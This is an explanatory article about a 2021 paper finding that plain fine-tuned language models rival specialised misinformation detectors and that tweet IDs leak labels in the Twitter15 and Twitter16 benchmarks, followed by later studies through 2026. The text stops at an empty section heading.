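# "The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection" by Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021)

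## The 2021 paper and the task it studied

Misinformation detection is the automatic classification of a post, claim or article as true, false or unverified, or as a rumour or non-rumour. Researchers compare their detectors on benchmarks, which are public datasets of labelled examples. *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, by Kellin Pelrine, Jacob Danovitch and Reihaneh Rabbany of McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, studies both the detectors and the benchmarks. It appeared at The Web Conference in April 2021. Pelrine and Danovitch contributed equally.

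Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany found that ordinary language models (neural networks already trained on large amounts of text) often match or beat specialised misinformation detectors after basic fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples of the task). They also found that a tweet's date alone is nearly enough to predict its label in Twitter16, a common benchmark, and that the language models do badly on a news event absent from their training data.

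Pelrine has since worked at the research organisation FAR.AI on AI persuasion, the safety of open-weight models and red-teaming (attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses), according to the Schmidt Sciences profile page *Kellin Pelrine*.

### What a detector learns from

To build a detector, researchers start with posts that people have already labelled. The detector turns each post into numbers and computes a score for every possible label. Training adjusts the detector's internal parameters, example by example, until the correct label tends to get the highest score. The researchers then run the detector on posts they held back from training and compare its predictions with the labels.

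The classifiers in the 2021 experiments got only the text of a tweet, so they could not look up whether the event happened. They could only use features of the text that went along with each label in the training data. Such a feature might be a reasonable clue, like a sensational tone, but it could equally be the name of a person who happened to appear in several false stories. Some newer systems do look things up. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), including Pelrine and Rabbany, tested GPT-4 with and without web search in their survey *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*.

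Pelrine and colleagues divide detectors into those that analyse content and those that analyse social context. *Fake News Early Detection* (2019) makes much the same distinction between "content-based" and "propagation-based" methods.

Content here mostly means text. Older detectors of this kind relied on features that a researcher chose by hand:

- counts of words or of pairs of adjacent words, often weighted so that words found in nearly every document matter less
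- the syntax and complexity of sentences
- the topic or the sentiment of the text as a whole

A fine-tuned language model needs no such list, because it builds its own numerical representation of the text.

Context means everything that happens around the post, including who shared it, what people replied, and how it spread from user to user. *Improving Generalizability of Fake News Detection Methods using Propensity Score Matching* describes a detector that looks for phrases of inquiry in users' comments, on the idea that readers who doubt a story will ask about it. A detector by Han and colleagues ignores the text entirely and applies a graph neural network (a network that computes over points and the links between them) to the pattern of sharing and features of the users.

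Of the eight detectors that Pelrine and colleagues chose to represent the best of the time, five combine text with context, such as users, replies or the pattern of sharing. One uses text alone, one combines text with objects recognised in images, and the eighth is Han's. The paper therefore often compares a language model given only the tweet with a detector that has more information. The text is available as soon as someone posts it, but replies and shares take time to accumulate, which delays any detector that depends on them.

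### Splits and scores

A split divides a benchmark into examples for training, tuning and testing. The detector learns its parameters from the training examples. The researcher uses the tuning examples (many papers call them the "development" or "validation" set) to make choices about the detector, such as how long to train it, and uses the test examples only for the final score. If a researcher tried twenty versions of a detector and kept the one that did best on the test examples, part of its score would be luck, and the score would drop on fresh data.

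A "70-10-20" split puts 70% of the examples in training, 10% in tuning and 20% in testing. Which examples go where matters more than the proportions. Suppose thirty tweets repeat the same false story. A random division will put some in training and some in testing, so the detector can score well by recognising the story. An event-separated split prevents this by keeping all tweets about one event in the same part.

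The scores in the paper are F1 scores, which combine two simpler measures. Take the label "false". Let $TP$ be the number of posts that the detector correctly calls false, $FP$ the number it wrongly calls false, and $FN$ the number of false posts it misses. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Precision is the share of the detector's "false" verdicts that are right. Recall is the share of the false posts that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

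$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If the test data contain 100 false posts and the detector flags 80 posts as false, 60 of them correctly, then precision is 75%, recall is 60%, and F1 is 66.7 out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be, so a detector can't make up for very low recall by being very precise on a few easy cases.

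With several labels there is one F1 score per label. Macro F1 averages them with equal weight, so for $K$ labels

$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_{1,k}.$$

The best earlier result on the benchmark Twitter15 shows how this works. It belongs to a detector by Qi Huang and colleagues, which links tweets, words and users in one graph. Pelrine and colleagues list its F1 scores as 92.9 for false tweets, 90.5 for true ones, 85.4 for unverified ones and 95.3 for tweets that are not rumours at all. The macro F1 is therefore

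$$\frac{92.9 + 90.5 + 85.4 + 95.3}{4} = 91.0.$$

Scores on the easiest and hardest labels differ by about ten points, which a table with only one average per detector doesn't show.

The main reason to report macro F1 rather than accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is that some labels can be much more common than others. If 90% of posts are true, a program that labels every post true is 90% accurate but useless. Its F1 is 94.7 for the true posts and 0 for the false ones, so its macro F1 is about 47. With four equally common labels, as in Twitter15, random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 25.

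### The benchmarks

Thibault and colleagues later collected 75 of these datasets and noted that each study had its own criteria for truth and falsity. Pelrine and colleagues used a smaller group that researchers had commonly used for other detectors, plus two recent datasets about COVID-19. The meaning of a score depends a good deal on how people gathered and labelled the dataset.

**PHEME** contains 6,425 tweets about nine unrelated news events. Its creators collected the tweets while the stories were still developing, and a journalist marked them as rumour or non-rumour. The annotators grouped the rumours by story, then marked each story as true or false if someone had confirmed which it was, or as unverified if the answer was still uncertain when collection ended. A rumour in PHEME can therefore be true. The five largest events account for about 90% of the tweets, and the largest is the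 Charlie Hebdo terror attack.

**Twitter15** and **Twitter16** contain 1,490 and 818 tweets, each labelled true, false, unverified or non-rumour. The datasets combine tweets about stories from fact-checking websites with random tweets. They also include unusually good records of how each tweet spread, which Pelrine and colleagues suspect is why so many designers of context-based detectors chose them.

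The datasets are also small. The version of Twitter16 with only true and false tweets has 412 examples. A test set of one fifth of them has about 82 tweets, so classifying one more correctly raises accuracy by more than a percentage point.

**FakeNewsNet** is far bigger. It consists of news articles checked by the fact-checking sites PolitiFact or GossipCop, together with tweets about those articles. Pelrine and colleagues retrieved 467,000 tweets for the PolitiFact part and 1.25 million for the GossipCop part. The labels, "real" and "fake", apply to the articles, so a tweet that links to a fake article to mock it would presumably count as fake too. Earlier work had classified the articles and used the tweets as supporting information. Pelrine and colleagues had built their system for tweets, so they classified each tweet and gave each article the majority label of its tweets. They left out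 articles with fewer than three tweets, as the earlier work had, and dropped two PolitiFact items that carried both labels.

**CoAID** covers misinformation about COVID-19 and includes tweets, articles and claims. It was new at the time, and its creators had published baseline scores only for the articles. A baseline is a simple method whose score a new method has to beat to show progress. Pelrine and colleagues wanted to supply baselines for the tweets, but under most splits virtually every model had an F1 above 95, which made it hard to distinguish good detectors from mediocre ones. Many tweets about the same news item had similar or identical text, so they tried assigning whole news items to one side of the split. They also tried shrinking the training data to make the problem harder. One attempt lowered the scores, but the result was unstable when they repeated the splitting and training,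 and they left CoAID out of the main comparison.

**WNUT-2020** comes from a competition in which programs had to sort tweets about COVID-19 into "informative" and "uninformative". Informative tweets report things like confirmed cases, deaths or the places a patient had visited. An uninformative tweet may still be true, so this is not a misinformation dataset. Pelrine and colleagues included it because finding useful posts and finding misleading ones are both text classification problems, and the same models apply to both.

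Even with a shared dataset, two published scores may not be comparable. Earlier researchers had cut up PHEME in so many ways that Pelrine and colleagues needed five versions of it to match them:

| Benchmark version | Labels | Division into training, tuning and test data |
|---|---|---|
| PHEME, nine events | true, false | 70-10-20 |
| PHEME, five largest events | rumour, non-rumour | 70-10-20 |
| PHEME, five largest events | true, false, unverified | 70-10-20 |
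| PHEME, nine events, 2,300 tweets with at least three replies each | true, false, unverified, non-rumour | 80-10-10 |
| PHEME, five largest events, separated by event | true, false, unverified | trains on four events, tests on Charlie Hebdo |
| Twitter15 and Twitter16 | true, false, unverified, non-rumour | 10% for tuning, the rest 75:25 |
| Twitter15 and Twitter16, 742 and 412 tweets | true, false | 70-10-20 |
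| PolitiFact and GossipCop | real, fake | 75-10-15, by article |
| WNUT-2020 | informative, uninformative | 70-10-20, set by the organisers |

Two rows of the table use the same five PHEME events and the same three labels, and differ only in whether the test event also appears in training. Comparing them is about as close as the paper comes to a controlled test of how a new event affects a detector's performance. Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany published the tweet IDs for every split to save later researchers trouble.

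### What researchers already knew about detectors failing elsewhere

Good scores on one dataset were already known to be a poor predictor of scores on another. In *In Search of Credible News* (2019), a classifier reached 99.36% accuracy on one set of test articles. The best accuracy fell to 85.53% on a second set, where one of the two classes came from a source outside the training data, and to 75.91% on a third, where both classes came from new sources. Always choosing the more common class would have scored 50.36% on the third set. We would expect this ordering if the classifier had partly learned to recognise its sources, though the sets may also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

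Przybyla (2020), in *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, reported that general-purpose text classifiers look good under simple evaluation but overfit to the sources in their training data, learning peculiarities of those sources that don't carry over to others. He gathered 103,219 documents from 223 online sources and designed two classifiers meant to respond to style instead. These kept high accuracy on topics and sources absent from their training data, so a method that uses only text can apparently avoid this overfitting.

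Pelrine and colleagues call *Conquering Cross-source Failure for News Credibility*, which Yen-Hao Huang, Liu and colleagues presented at the 2020 Web Conference, the work most related to their own. (The Twitter15 detector above is by Qi Huang and a different group.) Existing detectors did poorly when trained on one dataset and tested on another, which Yen-Hao Huang and colleagues call "cross-source failure". They proposed a new model to fix it.

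Pelrine and colleagues saw their results as supporting and extending that finding. Changing the dataset alters many things at once, including the labelling rules and the kind of text, so it is hard to tell which change made the detector fail. Pelrine and colleagues looked for similar failures within a single dataset, where a different split is enough to test the detector on a new topic or event. They also took the opposite approach to modelling, running general language models on the whole range of tasks to see where these worked well, rather than designing something new for the problem.

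## Plain language models against specialised detectors

A strong baseline is a simple method that does about as well as freely available tools allow. If a new detector beats one, its new components probably help. Beating a weak baseline is much weaker evidence of that. Suppose a detector combines a modern way of reading text with a map of how each tweet spread, and it outscores a program that counts words. The improvement may come entirely from how the detector reads text, with the map contributing nothing.

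Pelrine and colleagues complained that many recent papers on misinformation compared their detectors only with older methods. These included support vector machines (SVMs), which find a boundary between labels using features such as word counts; convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pick up patterns in short runs of words; and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a text in order and carry information forward. By then, BERT, a language model from 2018, and its successors dominated most work on language. Training one from scratch is very expensive, but anyone can download a trained copy. Pelrine and colleagues accepted comparisons with the older methods but wanted papers to include the newer models too.

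### Nine models and one recipe

They tested nine pretrained models, which range from 4 million to 468 million parameters:

- **Large:** Funnel Transformer (468 million), RoBERTa (355 million) and COVID-Twitter-BERT (340 million)
- **Medium:** BERTweet (135 million), DeCLUTR (125 million), BERT (110 million) and ELMo (94 million)
- **Small:** ALBERT (17 million) and BERT-Tiny (4 million)

Eight of the nine language models learned largely by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. ELMo, the exception, uses LSTMs to predict the next word in separate forward and backward passes through the text. BERTweet and COVID-Twitter-BERT learned from tweets. RoBERTa is essentially BERT with longer and better pretraining.

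To turn a language model into a detector, Pelrine and colleagues added a single layer. In most of the models, a special marker at the start of the tweet gets a vector $h$ that stands for the whole text. The new layer converts this vector into a probability for each label:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are new parameters, and the softmax function ensures that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. If the correct label is $y$, the training loss is $-\log p_y$, which is large when the detector gives $y$ a low probability. Fine-tuning reduces this loss by adjusting $W$, $b$ and every parameter of the language model.

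Pelrine and colleagues trained all nine models with the same settings, using batches of 32 tweets, a learning rate of 0.00001, and 50 passes through the training data (two for the much larger PolitiFact and GossipCop). They didn't test other settings to see which worked best, which probably handicapped the plain models and clearly handicapped DeCLUTR. It scored 36.6 on PolitiFact and 43.3 on GossipCop, where every other model with a result scored above 80, and they attribute its low scores to the settings. They ran each model five times and averaged the scores, except on WNUT-2020 and the held-out PHEME event, where the split was fixed and they ran each model once.

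### Seven wins in twelve

The table gives macro F1 scores for the best published detector and the best of the nine plain models.

| Benchmark version | Best published | Best plain model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME, five events, three labels | 66.7 | 87.7 (RoBERTa) | +21.0 |
| Twitter16, true/false | 75.9 | 95.7 (RoBERTa) | +19.8 |
| Twitter15, true/false | 82.5 | 94.4 (RoBERTa) | +11.9 |
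| PHEME, nine events, true/false | 82.5 | 93.2 (RoBERTa) | +10.7 |
| GossipCop | 85.0 | 92.8 (RoBERTa) | +7.8 |
| PHEME, nine events, four labels | 75.3 | 82.5 (RoBERTa) | +7.2 |
| PHEME, five events, rumour/non-rumour | 87.6 | 89.4 (RoBERTa) | +1.8 |
| WNUT-2020 | 91.0 | 90.6 (COVID-Twitter-BERT) | −0.4 |
| PolitiFact | 92.8 | 88.5 (BERTweet) | −4.3 |
| Twitter15, four labels | 91.0 | 83.5 (COVID-Twitter-BERT) | −7.5 |
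| Twitter16, four labels | 92.4 | 84.8 (RoBERTa) | −7.6 |
| PHEME, held-out event | 51.3 | 36.5 (BERT-Tiny) | −14.8 |

Picking the best of nine models after seeing their test scores makes the plain models look slightly better than they are. This matters little here, because RoBERTa alone outperforms the specialised detectors in all seven comparisons. Plain BERT, by then more than two years old, does so in six.

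The ELMo scores are close to a direct test of the complaint about weak baselines. With ELMo as the baseline, the specialised detector comes out slightly ahead, with published scores of 66.7 against 65.8 on PHEME with three labels and 82.5 against 81.7 on PHEME true/false. BERT is only a little larger than ELMo, and it scored 81.2 and 89.9 on the same two tasks.

Larger models did not consistently perform better. Funnel Transformer, the largest model, scored lower than RoBERTa on every benchmark where both have a result. BERT-Tiny, with about 1% of RoBERTa's parameters, slightly exceeded the published score on three benchmarks. However, it scored only 54.6 and 48.8 on the four-label versions of Twitter15 and Twitter16.

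The 0.4-point loss on WNUT-2020 shouldn't count in favour of specialised detectors, because the untuned language models lost to other language models that had been tuned. The two systems that tied for first place were a carefully tuned COVID-Twitter-BERT and a combination of COVID-Twitter-BERT with RoBERTa.

### How far the comparison goes

Pelrine and colleagues took the specialised detectors' scores from other researchers' papers and split the data in the same proportions, but the test examples may have differed. On a small dataset, this can change a score by several points. RoBERTa's results on Twitter16 true/false, for example, had a standard deviation of 2.8 over five runs. Such variation can't plausibly explain a gap of 20 points, but it could explain the 1.8-point gap on PHEME rumour/non-rumour.

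A more serious problem is that a tweet's date reveals much of its label in Twitter15 and Twitter16, and the true/false versions of these datasets account for two of the plain models' three largest wins. Without the four versions of these datasets, two of which the published detector won, the plain models win five of the remaining eight comparisons. Four of those five wins come from PHEME, with tweets about the same events in both training and test data, so they are closer to one result than to four independent ones.

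The comparison is also confounded because several published detectors combined replies or patterns of sharing with an older method for processing text. When RoBERTa beats one of these, its better text processing outweighs the extra information. That information may still be useful, since a detector with both might beat either. On the four-label versions of Twitter15 and Twitter16, Qi Huang and colleagues' graph-based detector led by more than seven points, although the date problem makes that result less reliable too.

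A specialised detector can be worth building for reasons other than its score. Pelrine and colleagues acknowledge that the published methods have other merits, such as producing explanations for their classifications, and that their own study did not test early detection. A moderator who has to justify removing a post might reasonably accept a score a few points lower to get a usable explanation. The paper's result is a problem mainly for researchers who present a higher score as the evidence that their design works.

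### Advice for later comparisons

The obvious remedy is to run the latest language models every time, but Pelrine and colleagues recognise that researchers don't always have the resources to do so. Their own experiments left out the largest models of the day. They suggest three alternatives.

Researchers can reuse another paper's scores for the latest models if its authors published their exact data split and the new detector uses the same one.

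Researchers can also build detectors whose language model is replaceable, and show that the whole detector beats that language model on its own. Such a design can improve as language models do, but the gains may be modest. *Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model* (2025) reports results for a rumour detector called PLAN with three different text components. On Twitter15, PLAN scored 80.2 with weighted word counts, 82.7 with BERT and 83.4 with LLaMA2, a model with 7 billion parameters. On PHEME the scores were 65.3, 68.7 and 70.2. These results are consistent with Pelrine and colleagues' warning that existing detectors might not combine well with newer language models.

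Finally, researchers can study information outside the text and show that a language model could not have extracted it from the text. For example, if certain users always write in a certain way, the text may already reveal the information in their history. To measure what an extra feature adds, researchers can train the same language model on the same split with and without it and compare the results.

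### GPT-4 as the new plain model

Two years later, some of the same researchers used GPT-4 as the plain language model. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) asked it whether statements were true without giving it any training examples, an approach called zero-shot prompting. Their main benchmark was LIAR, a collection of nearly 13,000 short statements with verdicts from PolitiFact.

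The best published accuracy on the true/false version of LIAR was 62%. GPT-4 reached 66.5% when the prompt asked for a 0 or a 1. When the prompt asked for a truthfulness score from 0 to 100, accuracy was 64.9% with a cut-off of 50 and 68.2% with a cut-off of 71, which worked best on the tuning data. Fine-tuned small models did nearly as well. ConvBERT, a variant of BERT, reached 66.7%, and eight of the nine small models tested beat 62%. So the 2021 finding also held on LIAR, which the 2021 paper had not used.

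GPT-4's advantage grew when the test data came from a different dataset. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on LIAR, using the 2021 code, and tested it on CT-FAN-22, a dataset of English and German news. On the English part, RoBERTa got 47.5% right, the best published method, which was trained on CT-FAN-22, got 54.7%, and GPT-4 got 67.8%. On the German part, GPT-4 got 57.6% with the prompt still in English, compared with a published result of 42.7%.

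GPT-4 might simply have seen PolitiFact's verdicts during its training. To reduce this risk, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues built LIAR-New from nearly 2,000 statements that PolitiFact checked after the main cutoff of GPT-4's training data. They also marked whether anyone could judge each statement as written. "The senator said the earth is flat", for instance, is impossible to judge without knowing which senator. Accuracy on the two extremes was as follows:

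| Statements in LIAR-New | GPT-4 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Possible to judge | 91.0% | 79.4% |
| Impossible to judge | 71.0% | 83.6% |

RoBERTa did better on the statements that nobody could judge from the text, so it can't have done this by assessing whether they were true. The researchers suggest that it exploited patterns in the dataset that wouldn't carry over to other data, which fits its poor result on CT-FAN-22.

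A different weakness of GPT-4 as a baseline was that its accuracy changed between versions. When the researchers repeated the 0-or-1 test on LIAR with a later version, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 56.0%. A published data split is of limited help if the model changes, so a comparison with a commercial model also has to record the exact version and prompt.

### Small and large models in 2025 and 2026

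Fine-tuned small models still beat larger models used zero-shot when the training and test data come from the same dataset. *MANTIS* (2026), a study of how rewriting a news article affects detectors, trained them on older articles from PolitiFact and GossipCop and tested them on the most recent fifth. RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 89.8 on PolitiFact and 74.3 on GossipCop. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a far larger model from 2026, scored 80.4 and 53.5 zero-shot. The prompt required a one-word answer and the models had no web search, so the test doesn't measure the best that a current model can do.

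Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, found a similar gap on a related task. They sorted 900 Reddit comments about three false or misleading claims by whether the comment spread the claim, corrected it or did neither. Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 62, while the best zero-shot model with generic labels, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 50. With labels written for each topic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 52 and 65. Part of RoBERTa's lead may come from learning the annotators' conventions. For the claim that Donald Trump told people to drink bleach, ridicule and political humour counted as spreading the claim, and a model given only the label "spreads misinformation" would have trouble applying that convention.

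Fine-tuning on labels alone, which worked well in 2021, looks much weaker when models are tested on datasets they weren't trained on. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 316,000 labelled claims from public datasets, then tested it on four other benchmarks. Its accuracy was 50.5% on a benchmark where half the items were fake, and 40.5% on one where always answering "real" would have scored 67%. They then trained the same model on 200,000 selected examples that included step-by-step explanations written by larger models. Accuracy rose to 68.0% and 87.1%, close to the 65.2% and 89.2% of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Small models can therefore compete outside their training datasets, but apparently not when fine-tuned on labels alone.

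The unaided performance of large models varies greatly with the task. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), GPT-5.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash all scored between 88 and 89 zero-shot at detecting cancer misinformation on Reddit, using an F1 average that gives common labels more weight. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 and early 2025 to reproduce PolitiFact's six-point verdicts. Standard models had a macro F1 of about 10 to 30. The best model reached 90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's articles, but the summaries included the verdicts, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the answer. Neither study tested a fine-tuned small model for comparison.

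The choice of baseline still affects how much a new method appears to achieve. *MANTIS* also proposes its own detector, which fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on each article together with whichever of six rewritten versions is currently hardest for the model. It scored 93.5 on PolitiFact, 3.7 points above RoBERTa. Fine-tuning the same Llama model on the original articles alone gave 93.0, so nearly all of that lead came from the larger language model. As intended, adding the rewritten versions reduced the share of correct verdicts that a rewrite could overturn, from 11.8% to 7.5%.

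## How a tweet's date can give away its label

Pelrine and colleagues noticed that tweets with different labels in Twitter15 and Twitter16 tended to come from different times. To measure how much this mattered, they trained a classifier using only the first two or three digits of each tweet's ID number. On Twitter16, it outscored all nine language models.

### How an ID encodes the time

Since November 2010 Twitter has generated its IDs with Snowflake, a system that lets many machines issue numbers at once without coordinating. Each ID combines a timestamp, a worker number and a sequence number, according to Twitter's *announcing snowflake*. The exact layout appears in WS-DL's *TweetedAt* (2019), a blog post by researchers who wanted to date deleted tweets. Let $t$ be the number of milliseconds since 01:42:54 UTC on 4 November 2010. Then

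$$\text{ID} = 2^{22}\,t + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 2^{22},$$

where $r$ holds the worker and sequence numbers. Dividing an ID by $2^{22}$ (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder gives back $t$.

The time therefore determines the leading digits. From August 2011 to May 2018 new IDs had 18 digits, so IDs with the same first three digits fall within a range of $10^{15}$. That range covers

$$\frac{10^{15}}{2^{22}} \approx 2.38 \times 10^{8} \text{ milliseconds} \approx 2.76 \text{ days}.$$

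Two digits cover ten times as much, about 28 days.

The smallest 18-digit ID that begins with 407 is $407 \times 10^{15}$. Dividing it by $2^{22}$ gives about 97.04 billion milliseconds, or 1,123.1 days. Adding that to the start date gives 04:15 UTC on 1 December 2013. The range of IDs beginning with 407 ends at 22:29 on 3 December.

The actor Paul Walker died in a car crash on 30 November 2013. Wu and Hooi (2022) point out in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* that his death is the largest event in Twitter15. All 80 tweets about it are labelled true. In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) print two of the dataset's tweets about the driver who died with him. The wording is almost identical, and the IDs begin with 407231 and 407236, which puts the tweets about 20 minutes apart on 1 December. A classifier that has learned to answer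 "true" for IDs beginning with 407 will label such tweets correctly without using their text.

### What the digits predict

Pelrine and colleagues used a random forest, a set of decision trees that each sort an example through a series of yes/no questions and then vote on its label. They let the trees grow up to 25 questions deep and otherwise kept the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard software library. Because the digits are its only input, the forest works roughly like a lookup table that returns, for each stretch of 2.8 days, the most common label among the training tweets from those days.

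Random guessing would score about 25. These are the F1 scores, with the best published detector (Qi Huang and colleagues' graph-based one) for comparison:

| Input or detector | False | True | Unverified | Non-rumour | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15, two digits | 62.4 | 65.6 | 61.1 | 99.4 | 72.1 |
| Twitter15, three digits | 73.0 | 69.5 | 79.7 | 98.2 | 80.1 |
| Twitter15, best published | 92.9 | 90.5 | 85.4 | 95.3 | 91.0 |
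| Twitter16, two digits | 83.5 | 87.6 | 82.1 | 90.7 | 86.0 |
| Twitter16, three digits | 90.7 | 95.3 | 84.4 | 92.9 | 90.8 |
| Twitter16, best published | 91.3 | 94.7 | 89.9 | 93.5 | 92.4 |

In their abstract, Pelrine and colleagues call the Twitter16 result "state-of-the-art", but in the body they write, more accurately, that it approaches the state of the art. The gap is 1.6 points, or roughly three tweets in a test set of about 184. RoBERTa, the best language model on this benchmark, scored 84.8.

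The date is a weaker clue on Twitter15, where the digits score 11 points below the published detector and less than four points below three of the nine language models. But the digits identify the non-rumours almost perfectly, and knowing the date to within a month is enough to do this.

The other benchmarks have this problem to a lesser degree or not at all. "Random guessing" here means guessing labels in proportion to their frequency in the training data.

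| Benchmark | Random guessing | Two digits | Three digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 50.1 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| GossipCop | 49.9 | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| CoAID | 35.1 | 49.5 | 46.2 |
| PHEME, nine events, four labels | 26.8 | 25.6 | 43.5 |
| WNUT-2020 | 51.4 | 34.6 | 51.4 |

PolitiFact is the most worrying of these datasets, because the date alone gets a classifier more than halfway from guessing to the best published score of 92.8. On CoAID and PHEME, the digits beat guessing but would make a poor detector. On WNUT-2020, three digits do exactly as well as guessing, and Pelrine and colleagues conclude that the organisers balanced the dataset well over time.

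The test on WNUT-2020 rules out a strong date clue at the scale of months, but it could miss a difference between one day and the next. IDs gained a nineteenth digit in May 2018, so for tweets from 2020 the first three digits only narrow the date to within four weeks, and the first two to within nine months. Every tweet from 28 November 2019 to 30 August 2020 has an ID beginning with 12. A forest with the same input for every tweet can only return the more common label each time, which would explain why it scores below random guessing on WNUT-2020 when given two digits. Anyone who repeats the test on recent tweets should use four digits or convert the IDs to dates.

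### Why words carry the same clue

The language models never received the tweet IDs, so the date could help them only through the text. Pelrine and colleagues illustrate this with the names of the two main candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. In Twitter15, 28 tweets contain "Clinton" and 44 contain "Trump", and every one is either unverified or a non-rumour. In Twitter16, where the counts are 42 and 63, some are false but again none are true. A classifier could learn from this data that no tweet about Trump or Clinton is true.

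In Twitter16, tweets containing "Steve" are almost always labeled "false", because one tweet about Steve Jobs having been adopted appears 12 times word for word and five more times with small changes. Jobs really was adopted, and his biological father was Syrian, as the tweet claims, so the label looks doubtful. In Twitter15, 78 of the 80 tweets about Paul Walker's death contain his name.

Wu and Hooi trace these patterns to the way researchers built the datasets. The researchers took a story that a fact-checking site had already judged, extracted neutral keywords such as names and places, searched Twitter for those words, and gave the story's label to every tweet they kept. Most tweets about a story appear within days of each other, so this procedure ties both the keywords and the dates to the label. It also mislabels some tweets. For example, the fact-checking site Snopes had rated a claim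 about the crash of flight MH17 false because of a fabricated image. The keyword search also found a tweet linking to an authentic Reuters photo, and the tweet was labeled false in Twitter15.

The designers of Twitter15 and Twitter16 also merged several older collections to get equal numbers of each label. The collections cover different events, and every Twitter16 tweet from one collection is true. When Mu and colleagues reduced Twitter16 to two labels, they found that the two groups of tweets did not overlap in time.

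### Whether detectors use such clues

The tweet-ID test shows that the data contains a clue, but not that RoBERTa or any other detector used it. Two detectors could get the same score in different ways, one by recognising Paul Walker and the other by recognising how people write when they report a confirmed death. Telling them apart requires changing the clue and checking whether the predictions change.

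Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, did this for several clues, though not for dates. In one experiment they sorted tweets and articles into two groups by topic, with politics and crime in one, for instance, and sport and health in the other. They trained detectors on data where one group was always real and the other always fake, then tested them on data where the pairing was reversed. As a control, they trained a second detector on a random sample of the same size. For a detector built on the language model DeBERTa, reversing the topics lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 47.8% on Twitter15 and from 78.9% to 52.6% on Twitter16.

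Those drops come from test sets of only 23 and 19 tweets, so they amount to six and five more mistakes, too few to be decisive. The effect also varied between datasets. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 35.1% on Tianchi, which had 57 test items. It stayed at 100% on a dataset about vaccines and rose on one about celebrities.

Their other experiment is stronger evidence. They had Llama 3 rewrite each text in two versions, for example one in simple words and one in complex words. During training, the real items had one kind of wording and the fake items had the other, and for testing they swapped the two. Averaged over 16 datasets, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 6.4%. Guessing would get about half right, so the detector must have followed the wording almost every time. When the clue was sentiment, the trained detector also became better at two unrelated sentiment tests, although nobody had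 given it sentiment labels. The accuracy of Llama 3, used as a detector without any training, barely changed, from 58.8% to 56.9%, but it was already not much better than guessing.

Wan and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which a clue matched the label perfectly throughout training, and accuracy recovered sharply when they added examples that broke the pattern. Unlike in the 2021 paper, they also kept the language model's parameters fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. Still, their detectors readily learned to use whatever predicted the label. Since the date predicts the label so well in Twitter16, the 2021 models probably used the names and phrases that go with it. More direct evidence comes from retests that separate training and test data by event or date, in which scores drop steeply.

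### Whether the date could be a fair clue

Real misinformation also comes in bursts, around elections, attacks and epidemics, so one could argue that a dataset with such bursts is realistic and that it is fair for a detector to use them.

A detector in use only receives posts written after its training data, so whatever it learned about the first days of December 2013 will never apply. Plenty of people must have posted false things on Twitter in those three days, but Twitter15 has so many true tweets from them because its creators happened to collect a large true story.

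The objection has some force for other kinds of timing. The number of hours since a news story broke could be a sensible feature, because early reports of any event may be less reliable and new events keep happening. The name of a person in a debunked story can also help a platform find further copies of it. But a benchmark score that depends on recognising old stories measures performance on that narrower task, and researchers have generally presented such scores as evidence that their detectors can tell true from false.

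### Repairing a dataset

Pelrine and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset run the tweet-ID test on it and report the result. A dataset with a poor result can still be useful, since later researchers can account for it when they design and interpret their experiments.

Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany also propose a way to repair affected datasets. False tweets are usually harder to find, so the researcher keeps these and replaces the others with new tweets from about the same time. If a dataset has false tweets from 3 March and true ones from July, the researcher discards the July tweets and collects true ones from around 3 March. The date then no longer distinguishes true tweets from false ones. The three authors thought Twitter16 was the best candidate because it is popular, badly affected and small.

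Matching the dates would not stop a tweet's words from giving away its label. Twitter16 would still contain seventeen false tweets about Steve Jobs, and Pelrine and colleagues concede that such keyword problems might be hard to fix. The replacement tweets would have to cover similar subjects, and someone would have to check that they were true. Researchers who study how tweets spread would also need new records of replies and shares.

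Wan and colleagues tried a different fix, using a language model to paraphrase or summarise every text before training and testing. Paraphrasing raised BERT's accuracy from 7.0% to 63.4% in the experiment with simple and complex words. This method would probably do little here, because a faithful summary of a tweet about Paul Walker would still contain his name.

In 2021 Pelrine and colleagues expected the repair to become easier, because Twitter had just given academics wider access to old tweets through its API, the interface programs use to retrieve data. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it replaced that API with a paid one. When Thibault and colleagues later tested GPT-4 on public datasets, limits on the new API kept them from retrieving the text of seven tweet collections.

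The test needs only a list of tweet IDs and labels because, as WS-DL note, an ID reveals when a tweet was posted even if the tweet is deleted or private.

### The 2025 audit

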